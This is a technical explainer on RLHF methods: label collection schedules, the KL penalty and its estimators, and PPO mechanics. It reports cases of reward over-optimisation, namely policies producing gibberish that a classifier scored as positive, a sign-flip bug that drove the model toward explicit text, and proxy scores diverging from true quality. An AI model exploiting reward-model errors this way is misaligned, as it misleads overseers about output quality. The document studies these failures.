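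Three rounds of this procedure raised the share of a one-billion-parameter model's TL;DR summaries that beat the reference summary from 62.9% to 73.6%, with a larger reward model used in place of people. The weights probably account for only a small part of the gain. Ratios for whole texts can be enormous, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original model. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons, the new penalty alone won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%.

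*The Flip Side of RLHF* has the reward model itself label the policy's new texts. The model scores a group of responses, drops the ambiguous ones, and trains on the rest as good and bad examples. This keeps the training data close to what the policy writes but adds no new human judgments. If r overrates the sentence full of hugs, training on its own labels will tend to reinforce the mistake.

### Collecting labels while the policy changes

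Ziegler and colleagues dealt with distribution shift by asking people about texts from π. With online collection, the program keeps sending new continuations to labelers throughout policy training and retrains r on the answers. A formula sets how many labels it must have before episode n:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/Nπ)²)

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before policy training, N is the final number of labels, and Nπ is the total number of episodes (two million). At the halfway point, n/Nπ is 1/2 and the last bracket is 1 − 1/4, so the program needs three-quarters of the later labels by then. The next table shows the whole schedule, with an invented N₀ of 10,000 and an N of 60,000.

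| Share of episodes completed | Share of later labels needed | Total labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 19% | 19,500 |
| 25% | 44% | 31,875 |
| 50% | 75% | 47,500 |
| 75% | 94% | 56,875 |
| 90% | 99% | 59,500 |
| 100% | 100% | 60,000 |

The paper doesn't explain the shape of the curve, but early labels are more useful because a label can only influence later episodes. The drawback of labeling early is that labelers see few texts from the final policy.

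If labelers have returned fewer than l(n) labels, policy training pauses. To make this less likely, the program sends out more queries whenever it has requested fewer than l(n) + 1,000 labels in total. Offline collection is the special case N = N₀, where the program requests no labels after the start and trains r only once.

In an online run, the program trains r once before the first episode and retrains it 19 times, at evenly spaced label counts l(n). The number of episodes between retrainings grows during the run. If each retraining follows another twentieth of the labels collected after the initial training, the first comes after 2.5% of the episodes, the tenth after 29% and the last after 78%. The policy trains on a fixed r for the rest of the run.

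Each retraining discards the old reward model and starts from a fresh copy of ρ with a new random last layer, which is trained in one pass through all the labels so far. Updating the old r would be quicker, but it would risk overfitting if it reused old labels, or forgetting what they taught if it used only new ones. With the numbers in the table, the 20 trainings process 675,000 queries in total, about 11 times as many as one offline training on 60,000. Normalisation is essential here because the scale of the policy's reward would otherwise change with every retraining.

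The researchers also use some queries to measure how much π has improved. At a constant rate, the program sends labelers sets with two continuations from ρ and two from π, and the researchers track the share of picks that go to π. The program also adds these sets to r's training data, where they are probably useful because they compare π's texts directly with ρ's. From a set of four texts from π, r can learn only which of π's texts are better than others.

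### The costs of online collection and the case for batches

Online collection gave better results on summarisation and made little difference on the style tasks, but Ziegler and colleagues decided not to continue with it. Their software had to gather labels, retrain r and train π at the same time, on many machines. It took longer to write than three separate programs would have, and a bug in any part could ruin the whole run.

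Debugging was slow for the same reason. The researchers couldn't easily test a change to one part, such as the reward model, while keeping everything else the same. They often had to switch to offline training to find a problem, then switch back, and repeat the process when another problem appeared.

OpenAI also lists poor quality control as a drawback of online collection, because answers had to come back in about 30 minutes. The offline experiments had the same problem, because the researchers had expected online collection to be crucial and so collected all their labels under that time limit. Their comparison of the two methods therefore leaves out one of the main advantages of offline collection, having time to check the labels.

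They proposed batched collection as a compromise:

1. Collect a large batch of choices between texts from ρ.
2. Train r on the batch, then keep it fixed.
3. Train π with this r.
4. Collect another batch of choices, now between texts from π, and retrain r from scratch on all the labels so far.
5. Repeat.

When labels are collected in batches, labelers can take days over each batch, and researchers can inspect the answers before using them. Researchers can also work on the reward model r separately, using a fixed dataset. But r goes out of date during each round of policy training. Ziegler and colleagues cite 2016 work on dialogue in which online and batched training performed about equally well in simulation.

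Batches also give researchers time to choose which texts to ask about. Researchers use the human choices only to train r, which is ordinary supervised learning, so existing methods for picking informative examples (active learning) apply directly. For example, a program could select the queries for which r's predictions are least certain. Stiennon and colleagues adopted batched collection the following year.

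### Recent comparisons of the three methods

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared the three approaches at Google DeepMind, using a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and up to 200,000 choices between pairs of responses. Their offline method collects all the choices between responses from the original model. The batched method retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the data so far after every 25,600 choices. The online method makes small updates to both after every 64 choices and never resets them.

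Batched and online collection both did much better than offline. Shorter rounds make the batched method more effective, but each round trains two new models, so the method soon requires too much computation. Updating the existing models instead of retraining them avoids this problem. However, earlier online methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Their training signal for each response is its predicted chance of beating the other one, minus a half, so the two signals in a pair add up to zero. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to every signal.

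A fourth method added active learning. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predict which response in every pair would win. The program then selects the pair on which their predictions vary most for a human to judge. For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, it selected "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", a pair that would have provided very little information. This method also makes near copies less common in the data. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched offline training on 200,000. The paper projects a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at one million choices, but this extrapolates well beyond the data.

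A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, made the choices in the experiment and also evaluated the final policies, so no people took part. It labels immediately, applies the same standard throughout, and does not take shortcuts such as picking the longest option. The result is good evidence that labels on the policy's current texts are more useful than labels on old ones, but it leaves open whether the advantage would hold despite the delays and lapses in quality that made online collection so difficult in 2019.

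Some experiments with DPO suggest that fresh texts aren't always better. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that preferences between the model's own responses helped more with mathematics and coding, while preferences between responses from elsewhere helped more with creative writing and personal recommendations. It recommends mixing the two. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that the better source depends on how far training has progressed. Llama-3 did better with its own responses throughout. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, did better with outside responses, and Zephyr needed outside responses first and its own afterwards, perhaps because a weak model doesn't write anything good enough to learn from.

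The outside responses in these two papers can be better than anything the model writes. Ziegler and colleagues' offline data lacked this advantage because every continuation came from ρ, the model they wanted to improve.

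## The penalty for moving away from the original model

With the KL penalty subtracted, the full reward for a continuation is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

In the bakery example, the penalty on the sentence about the warm roll was 0.3. If β is 0.1, the logarithm must be 3, so π is about 20 times as likely as ρ to write that sentence. When π is less likely than ρ to write something, the logarithm is negative and the penalty turns into a bonus. But the average over everything π writes can't be negative. That average is the KL divergence:

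KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

The KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original is zero only when every continuation has the same probability under both models. Training aims to maximize the average reward minus β times this divergence.

### What the penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the penalty. It encourages variety in π's output. It keeps that output near the kind of text that r learned to score. For the style tasks, it also has to keep the text coherent and on topic, since labelers judged only style.

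An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows how one term can do all this:

−KL(π, ρ) = H(π) + Σ π(y|x) · ln ρ(y|x)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is high when π spreads its probability over many texts. Reinforcement learning programs often add entropy to the reward as a bonus for variety. The other term is high when π generates texts that are also likely under ρ, which in practice means normal English.

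Ziegler and colleagues tried training without the penalty, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. For three prompts, the model wrote the same continuation: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", with an exclamation mark at each end. They then tried an entropy bonus in place of the penalty. The output became more varied, mixing the names Liam and Chloe with "Love this ride" and fragments of words, but it was still gibberish. The classifier rated both models' output 99.97% likely to be positive.

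The entropy bonus restores H(π) but not the term containing ρ, so it makes the text more varied but not intelligible. Labelers' mistakes can't explain the gibberish, since no labelers took part. The classifier had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, which doesn't require recognising nonsense.

### The night the reward was reversed

According to OpenAI, a code change in Ziegler and colleagues' project once introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The same bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty, which left the penalty working but the reward reversed.

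The bug probably reversed the sign of R as a whole and then reversed the penalty a second time, which leaves −r − β · ln(π/ρ). If it had reversed both terms only once, the program would have rewarded π for moving away from ρ, and the text would have been incoherent instead of fluent. With the reward that remains, π learns to write whatever labelers like least, as long as it is natural English.

Labelers had to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model quickly learned to write only that kind of text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggest a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, so that any labeler could stop a run that was going wrong.

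The penalty worked as intended throughout. It keeps text close to what ρ might generate, and a model trained on web pages and novels can generate a lot of unwanted text.

### The best possible policy

If a policy could assign any probabilities at all, the one with the highest average R would be

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all continuations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, solve for the reward, as DPO does:

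r(x, y) = β · ln[π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β · ln Z(x)

Now put this into the average of R for any policy π. The terms containing ρ cancel, leaving

average R = β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible continuations, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and ρ gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. At β = 1, multiplying each probability by exp(r) gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Dividing these by their sum, 1.75, gives the probabilities in the table. The other columns use smaller values of β.

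| | Reference model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 | under 0.001 |
| Reward 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.35 | under 0.001 |
| Reward 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.52 | over 0.999 |
| Average reward | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.38 | 2.00 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 2.99 |

At β = 1, the continuation most probable under ρ is still slightly more likely than the others. At β = 0.5, the fine-tuned model produces the highest-reward continuation more than half the time, and at β = 0.1 it almost never produces any other.

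Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for CNN/Daily Mail and β = 0.03 for TL;DR, with rewards normalised to a standard deviation of 1. Under the formula for the optimal policy, one extra unit of reward multiplies a text's odds by about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and by about 300 trillion at β = 0.03. Their trained policies can't have come close to that optimum. In a test on the style task with the sentiment classifier, there was still a clear gap between the trained policy and the optimal one after two million episodes. The final policy therefore depends on the length of training as well as on β.

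### How much variety survives

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the best policy gives some probability to every output ρ can produce, and concludes that the policy can't collapse onto a few outputs. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak. In the β = 0.1 column, two of the three continuations still have some probability, but a thousand samples would probably include neither.

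A real network may also be unable to represent the best policy, so training can only reach one near it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β then favours narrow policies. Suppose one policy answers correctly 99% of the time by always using the same method, at a KL divergence of 8 nats, and another answers correctly 97% of the time using many methods, at 2 nats. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the narrow policy scores 0.91 after the penalty at β = 0.01, and the varied policy scores 0.95. At β = 0.001, the narrow policy scores higher, with 0.982 against 0.968. The two policies score equally at a β of about 0.003, and the narrow one scores higher at any smaller value.

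The direction of the KL divergence also affects the penalty. It averages over texts sampled from π, so texts that π no longer produces are left out. If ρ produces two kinds of story equally often and π drops one kind completely, the KL divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At β = 0.1, that is a penalty of 0.07 units of reward. The divergence in the other direction, KL(ρ, π), would be infinite.

*ARMOR* (2026) measured both directions of the KL divergence while training models to reason. Raising β sharply reduced KL(π, ρ), the quantity in the penalty, but KL(ρ, π) fell much more slowly. The models' writing stayed close to the reference model's, but they lost other useful ways of reasoning.

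*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces mode collapse to maximising average reward, which always favours putting more probability on the best outcome. The KL penalty only counteracts this, and someone has to tune its strength. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that common outcomes earn less. The KL penalty then only has to keep the policy near the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues had no such correction, so the variety of their model's outputs depended on choosing a suitable β and stopping training in time.

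### Choosing β

The same β can give different results. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training:

e = (KL(π, ρ) − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

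The error e is the fraction by which the measured divergence is above or below the target. With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 11, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the largest change possible in one step. If the divergence is below the target, β falls by the same rule, which lets the policy move further from the original model.

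Even at the maximum rate, doubling β takes 35 steps. If the controller acts once per batch, a single unusual batch has little effect on β, and a style run of about 1,950 batches leaves plenty of time for β to double.

The target divergence was 10 nats for sentiment and 6 nats for descriptiveness. At 10 nats, π is typically about 22,000 times as likely as ρ to write the continuations that π produces. Over 24 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.5 per token, compared with about 1.3 for 6 nats.

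The summarisation runs used the fixed values of β. Later OpenAI projects also relied on judgment to set the penalty. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes choosing β ad hoc to reach a divergence that seemed reasonable, and using 0.02 for most runs. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues got the best results with a β of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor results at 0 and 2. These values aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards to a standard average but didn't rescale them. They also found that the penalty didn't stop scores on public language benchmarks from falling, so they mixed in further training on the pretraining text.

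### When a higher reward means worse text

A policy can earn higher scores from r while its writing gets worse. Measuring this with people would take a great many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, then trained policies to score well on the proxies. The experiment treated the gold model's scores as true quality, and because the gold model could score any number of responses, they could track how quality changed as the policies trained.

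At first both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell, while the proxy score kept going up. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The first term represents the gains from training, and the second represents the damage from exploiting the proxy's errors. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked higher and at a greater divergence. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but exploited the proxy no more than a small one did, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

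Sampling n responses and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest can also over-optimise the reward, as reinforcement learning can. This method gives a KL divergence from ρ of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so Ziegler and colleagues' 10-nat target is equivalent to picking the best of about 60,000 samples, and 6 nats to picking the best of about 1,100. However, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence than this sampling method for the same improvement.

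"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports a result that is awkward for the 2019 method: the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Most of the paper's experiments used no penalty (β = 0). With the penalty, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from the original model. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance without a matching rise in the gold score, which widened the gap between them. The paper warns that this result could be sensitive to the training settings, and PPO also limits how far the policy moves in each update.

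This result weakens the case for using the penalty to protect against errors in r, at least where someone can measure true quality and stop at the peak. It is less relevant to the style tasks. The gold model judged whole responses, but labelers on those tasks judged only style, so the reward was not trained to favor coherence.

How much penalty a policy needs also depends on the quality of the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as the penalty coefficient β shrank. With a 70-billion-parameter one, performance held up better and peaked at a lower β. Lowering β raised scores on AlpacaEval but lowered them on school mathematics problems. AlpacaEval scores rose because GPT-4 was the judge and the reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences.

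### Rewards based on thin data

Zhu and colleagues proved that a policy that follows a fitted reward can perform poorly even when the fitting method is sound. They constructed a problem with four possible actions in which always taking the action with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons people make. Fitting still converges in their setting, but only for the differences that the data covers well.

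Suppose labelers compare common continuations thousands of times but an unusual one only once, and in that comparison someone picks the unusual one by mistake. Its fitted reward is then too high. A policy that always picks the continuation with the highest fitted reward will pick it, and more comparisons among the common continuations won't correct the error.

Zhu and colleagues address this with pessimism, which means the policy uses the low end of the range that the data allows for each reward instead of the best estimate. The fewer comparisons an option has, the more this lowers its reward. In the same four-action problem, the limit on the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so four times as much data halves it.

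The calculation is difficult for a neural network, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using a penalty for leaving the original policy as a substitute. This makes sense with offline collection, because all the labeled texts came from ρ, so a text that ρ rarely writes probably has few labeled texts like it. The penalty is a worse substitute with online collection, because labelers judge many texts from π. The reward r may be quite reliable on texts like those, but the penalty still measures the distance from ρ.

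Like their result on rankings, the theorem assumes a linear reward. It compares pessimism with taking the top-scoring action, which corresponds to β = 0, so it explains why some restraint is necessary but doesn't determine which β to use.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

Nobody can add up the KL divergence over every possible continuation, so programs estimate it from the texts that π happens to write. Researchers use three estimates, known as K1, K2 and K3. For a token with probability π under the policy and ρ under the reference model, let s = ρ/π. Then:

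- K1 = −ln s
- K2 = (ln s)²/2
- K3 = s − 1 − ln s

K1 is the logarithm in Ziegler and colleagues' formula. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and π gives each a probability of one half:

| Token | π | ρ | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Average | | | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

The K1 and K3 estimates both average to the true divergence of 0.144, but K1 swings between positive and negative values while K3 stays closer to 0.144. K3 therefore looks like the better choice, and it became common through GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a successor to PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt.

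But training uses the gradient of the divergence, not its value. Changing the policy's parameters changes the average estimate because it changes both the estimate for each text and the texts π generates. Ziegler and colleagues put the penalty in the reward, which accounts only for the change in the texts generated. GRPO puts it directly in the loss, which accounts only for the change in each text's estimate.

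K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient because the part it leaves out averages to zero, since raising the probability of some texts must lower that of others by the same total. For the same reason, K1 in the loss gives only noise. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) warns that differentiating an estimate usually fails to enforce the intended penalty. It lists the 2019 code as an example, apparently in error, since Ziegler and colleagues' formula puts the penalty in the reward.

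Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in both places by training two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems:

| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient, stable | Wrong gradient, often unstable |
| K3 | Wrong gradient, collapsed | Wrong gradient, stable |

K3 in the loss is stable because it happens to give the gradient of the divergence in the other direction, from ρ to π, at each token. But K1 in the reward, the 2019 formula, gave the best results of the four versions. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions than with K3 in the loss. Llama's were 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on science.

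Other methods also give the correct gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) both show that K2, despite its wrong value, gives the correct gradient when used in the loss on text written by the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also describes an estimate that has K3's value but K2's gradient. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found K2 stable and K3 badly unstable in diffusion language models, which don't write text strictly from left to right. Shah and colleagues' finding that K3 is stable in the loss may therefore not hold for every kind of model.

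*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a corrected form of K3. If π gives a token a probability of 0.001 and ρ gives it 0.1, then s is 100, and using K3 in the loss raises the token's probability with a weight of 100. Such updates are noisy and can build up until the text gets worse. DeepSeek multiplied K3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the slightly older policy that generated it. When the two policies are the same, the weight in this example falls from 100 to ln 100, or 4.6.

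### Training without the penalty

Some recent training methods omit the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published method for training models on long chains of reasoning, drops it because these models must move far from the original model. Its reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, so there is no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics, while other subjects benefit from different strengths. Lower values of β also gave higher scores in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

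The penalty sometimes makes hardly any difference. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics and got an average accuracy of 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it.

Other experiments on checkable problems support keeping the penalty. In *APO* (2025), a model that reasons about images learned faster without the penalty, but its reasoning later declined and it did worse on general benchmarks throughout. The model trained with the penalty kept improving. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. A β that small is very unlikely to have kept the policy close to the reference model, so the penalty must sometimes help by steadying the updates.

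Shah and colleagues found a similar benefit in asynchronous training, where the texts come from a copy of the policy that is several updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with a β of 0.005. They add that regularly replacing the reference model with the current policy can also close the gap. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the only reward came at the end, but that term measured the distance from the policy that had just written the texts, not from an original model.

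The argument for dropping the penalty is strongest when a program can check the answers. A correct proof is correct no matter how little it resembles what ρ would have written, but r may give an answer too high a score because it differs from what ρ would have written. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the penalty as a typical part of RLHF, because the policy may exploit errors in the reward model.

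*RLBFF* (2025), a method that turns human feedback into yes-or-no judgments, also keeps the penalty. When training the final policy, the researchers tried β values of 0.01 and 0.05 and found 0.01 better, but they didn't try zero. When using reinforcement learning to train a reward model that writes out its judgments, they tried five values from 0.001 to 0.3, and 0.01 was again the best.

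## Training the policy with PPO, step by step

The last part of the method changes the policy π so that its continuations earn a higher R(x, y). Ziegler and colleagues used PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. For each batch, the program goes through these steps:

1. Take a set of prompts and have π write one continuation for each.
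2. Score each finished continuation with r.
3. Compute the log-probability of every token under π and under ρ.
4. Charge the KL penalty at every token and add r's score at the last one.
5. Work out how much better or worse than expected each token turned out.
6. Update π's parameters four times using these results, then discard the batch.

### A reward for every token

The penalty divides naturally among the tokens, because the logarithm of a continuation's probability is a sum with one term per token:

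reward at token t = −β · [ln π(token t) − ln ρ(token t)]

The last token also receives r(x, y). The per-token rewards add up to R(x, y), so dividing the penalty across tokens doesn't change its total.

Hugging Face's 2023 reproduction of the code, by Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra, includes a small example with the prompt "usually" and the continuation ", he would", which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into three tokens. The table uses the example's log-probabilities, rounded to two decimals, its reward model score of 0.4, and β = 0.1.

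| Token | ln π | ln ρ | Difference | −β × difference | Score from r | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "," | −3.65 | −3.32 | −0.33 | +0.033 | | 0.033 |
| "he" | −5.04 | −5.00 | −0.04 | +0.004 | | 0.004 |
| "would" | −3.23 | −3.87 | +0.64 | −0.064 | 0.4 | 0.336 |
| Total | −11.92 | −12.19 | +0.27 | −0.027 | 0.4 | 0.373 |

The policy is about 1.9 times as likely as ρ to write "would" here, so that token gets a penalty. It is less likely than ρ to write the comma, so the comma gets a small bonus. On the first batch of a run, π and ρ are identical, so every penalty is zero.

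The table subtracts β times the difference, following the formula in Ziegler and colleagues' paper. Hugging Face's written explanation of this step adds it instead, which would reward π for moving away from ρ.

### Why one score has to reach every token

A language model produces only next-token probabilities, so to make a good continuation more likely, the program must change the probabilities of its tokens.

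The mathematics leads to the same place. The average reward is the sum of π(y|x) · R(x, y) over all continuations. The gradient of π(y|x) equals π(y|x) times the gradient of ln π(y|x), so

gradient of average reward = average of R(x, y) · gradient of ln π(y|x)

The program can estimate the right-hand side from samples, without using the internals of r or computing how the score would change if one word changed. Because ln π(y|x) is a sum over tokens, R(x, y) multiplies each token's gradient.

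In its simplest form, this rule gives every token in a continuation equal credit. When r returns 1.4 for "Her aunt hugged her and handed her a warm roll", the word "and" is reinforced as much as "hugged". The estimate is still right on average, because "and" also appears in gloomy continuations with low scores, and most of the undeserved credit cancels over many samples. But the estimate from any one batch is noisy.

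Two changes reduce the noise without changing the average gradient. A token can't affect penalties charged before it, so the program can leave those out when computing the token's credit. It can also subtract a baseline, which is a prediction of the reward made before the token was chosen. If every continuation in a batch scores between 2 and 3, the update without a baseline pushes up the probability of all of them. With a baseline of 2.5, it pushes up the probability of those that score above 2.5 and pushes down the probability of those that score below.

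### The value head and advantages

PPO uses a learned baseline. In the 2019 code, this baseline comes from the value head, a second output layer on π's network that predicts, at each position, the total reward still to come. Training reduces the squared difference between these predictions and the rewards that follow.

The value head shares almost all its parameters with the policy. Ziegler and colleagues couldn't make such sharing work for the reward model because they had so few human choices, but the value head gets new targets from every episode. Its weights start at zero, as Hugging Face's reproduction shows, so it initially predicts a reward of 0 everywhere, which is a sensible first guess when r has a mean of 0 on texts from ρ.

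The advantage of a token is the amount by which things turned out better than the value head had predicted. To calculate it, the program first finds the surprise at each token:

surprise = reward at this token + prediction after it − prediction before it

No reward remains after the last token, so the prediction there counts as 0. The advantage adds up the surprises from this token onward, multiplying each later one by another factor of λ:

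advantage = surpriseₜ + λ · surpriseₜ₊₁ + λ² · surpriseₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 1, the advantage is the total reward that followed minus the prediction before the token. With λ = 0, it depends only on how the prediction changed at the next step. This estimate is less noisy, but it is misleading if the value head is inaccurate. Hugging Face's 2024 replication of Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work used λ = 0.95.

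Suppose the value head predicted 0.10 before the comma, 0.15 before "he" and 0.50 before "would". With λ = 0.95:

| Token | Prediction before | Reward | Prediction after | Surprise | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "," | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.15 | 0.083 | 0.271 |
| "he" | 0.15 | 0.004 | 0.50 | 0.354 | 0.198 |
| "would" | 0.50 | 0.336 | 0 | −0.164 | −0.164 |

The continuation as a whole did better than the 0.10 predicted at the start, so the comma has a positive advantage. "Would" has a negative advantage, even though it received the entire score of 0.4, because the value head had predicted 0.50 by then. PPO will make "he" more likely in this context and "would" less likely.

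These judgments are only as good as the predictions. If 0.50 was a bad guess, "would" gets the blame for the value head's mistake.

### The clipped ratio

Generating text is slow, so PPO uses each batch for several updates. After the first update, however, π is no longer the policy that wrote the batch. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability when the policy wrote it:

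ratio = π_now(token) / π_then(token)

Both probabilities in this ratio come from the policy, at two points a few updates apart. The reference model ρ is not used in the ratio, only in the penalty.

Multiplying the ratio by the advantage gives a quantity to maximise, but nothing in it discourages an enormous change based on a single batch. PPO therefore maximises

min[ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A]

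Here A is the advantage, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range. With the usual ε of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

The token "he" had a probability of about 0.0065 when π generated it and has an advantage of 0.198. Suppose three updates raise the probability to 0.0081, a ratio of 1.25. The unclipped product is 1.25 × 0.198 = 0.248, and the clipped one is 1.2 × 0.198 = 0.238. PPO takes the smaller, 0.238, which stays the same if the ratio rises further, so this token contributes no gradient to the fourth update.

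Taking the minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. Suppose updates for other tokens raise the ratio for "would" to 1.25, although its advantage is −0.164. The unclipped product is −0.205 and the clipped one is −0.197. PPO again takes the smaller, which is now the unclipped one, so the gradient pushes the probability back down. If PPO used only the clipped product, the gradient would be zero and the mistake would not be corrected.

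| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Push up | Push up | No push |
| Negative advantage | No push | Push down | Push down |

Clipping doesn't guarantee small changes. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits the incentive to move the ratio further, but not the ratio itself. All tokens share the same parameters, so an update for one token can move another token's ratio out of the range. When Hugging Face ran the original code, ratios early in training ranged from 0.74 to 1.23.

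Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on updates, which is worse than acting at random. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping scored 0.74. That penalty was based on distance from the policy before the update, while Ziegler and colleagues' penalty is based on distance from ρ.

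### The 2019 settings

| Setting | Style tasks | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 2 million | 2 million |
| Continuations per batch | 1,024 | 512 |
| Passes through each batch | 4 | 4 |
| Parameter updates in a full run | About 7,800 | About 15,600 |
| Initial learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Discount | 1 | 1 |
| Dropout | None | None |

Each pass (a PPO epoch) used the whole batch for a single update. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues halved both the batch size and the learning rate.

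A discount below 1 makes rewards count for less the later they come. In a long game, it balances immediate gains against distant ones. A summary gets its score at the end, so a discount would only weaken the signal to the early tokens. At a discount of 0.99, the first of 75 tokens would get credit for less than half of the final score. Lambert reports that nearly all RLHF systems still use a discount of 1, though he thinks lower values may become useful again for agents that take many separate actions, such as browsing the web or running code.

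Dropout would interfere with PPO's ratio because its randomness would cause the same parameters to give the same token two different probabilities. The ratio would then differ from 1 before any update, and the KL penalty would also be unreliable.

### The 2023 reproduction

Huang, Liu and von Werra rewrote the 2019 code in PyTorch. On the sentiment and descriptiveness tasks, their version and the original produced nearly identical learning curves.

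This is strong evidence that the Hugging Face team understood what the code does, but weaker evidence about the paper's results. OpenAI's public code runs only with the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is about a sixth the size of the main model. The labels came from the original project, and no new labelers compared the outputs. OpenAI's copies of the text datasets had become partly corrupted, so the team substituted similar datasets.

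The reproduction also documents choices that the paper mentions briefly or leaves out:

- The program divides by the temperature when it computes log-probabilities, as well as when it samples. Hugging Face left this out in an informal test, and the KL divergence rose faster than expected while performance got worse.
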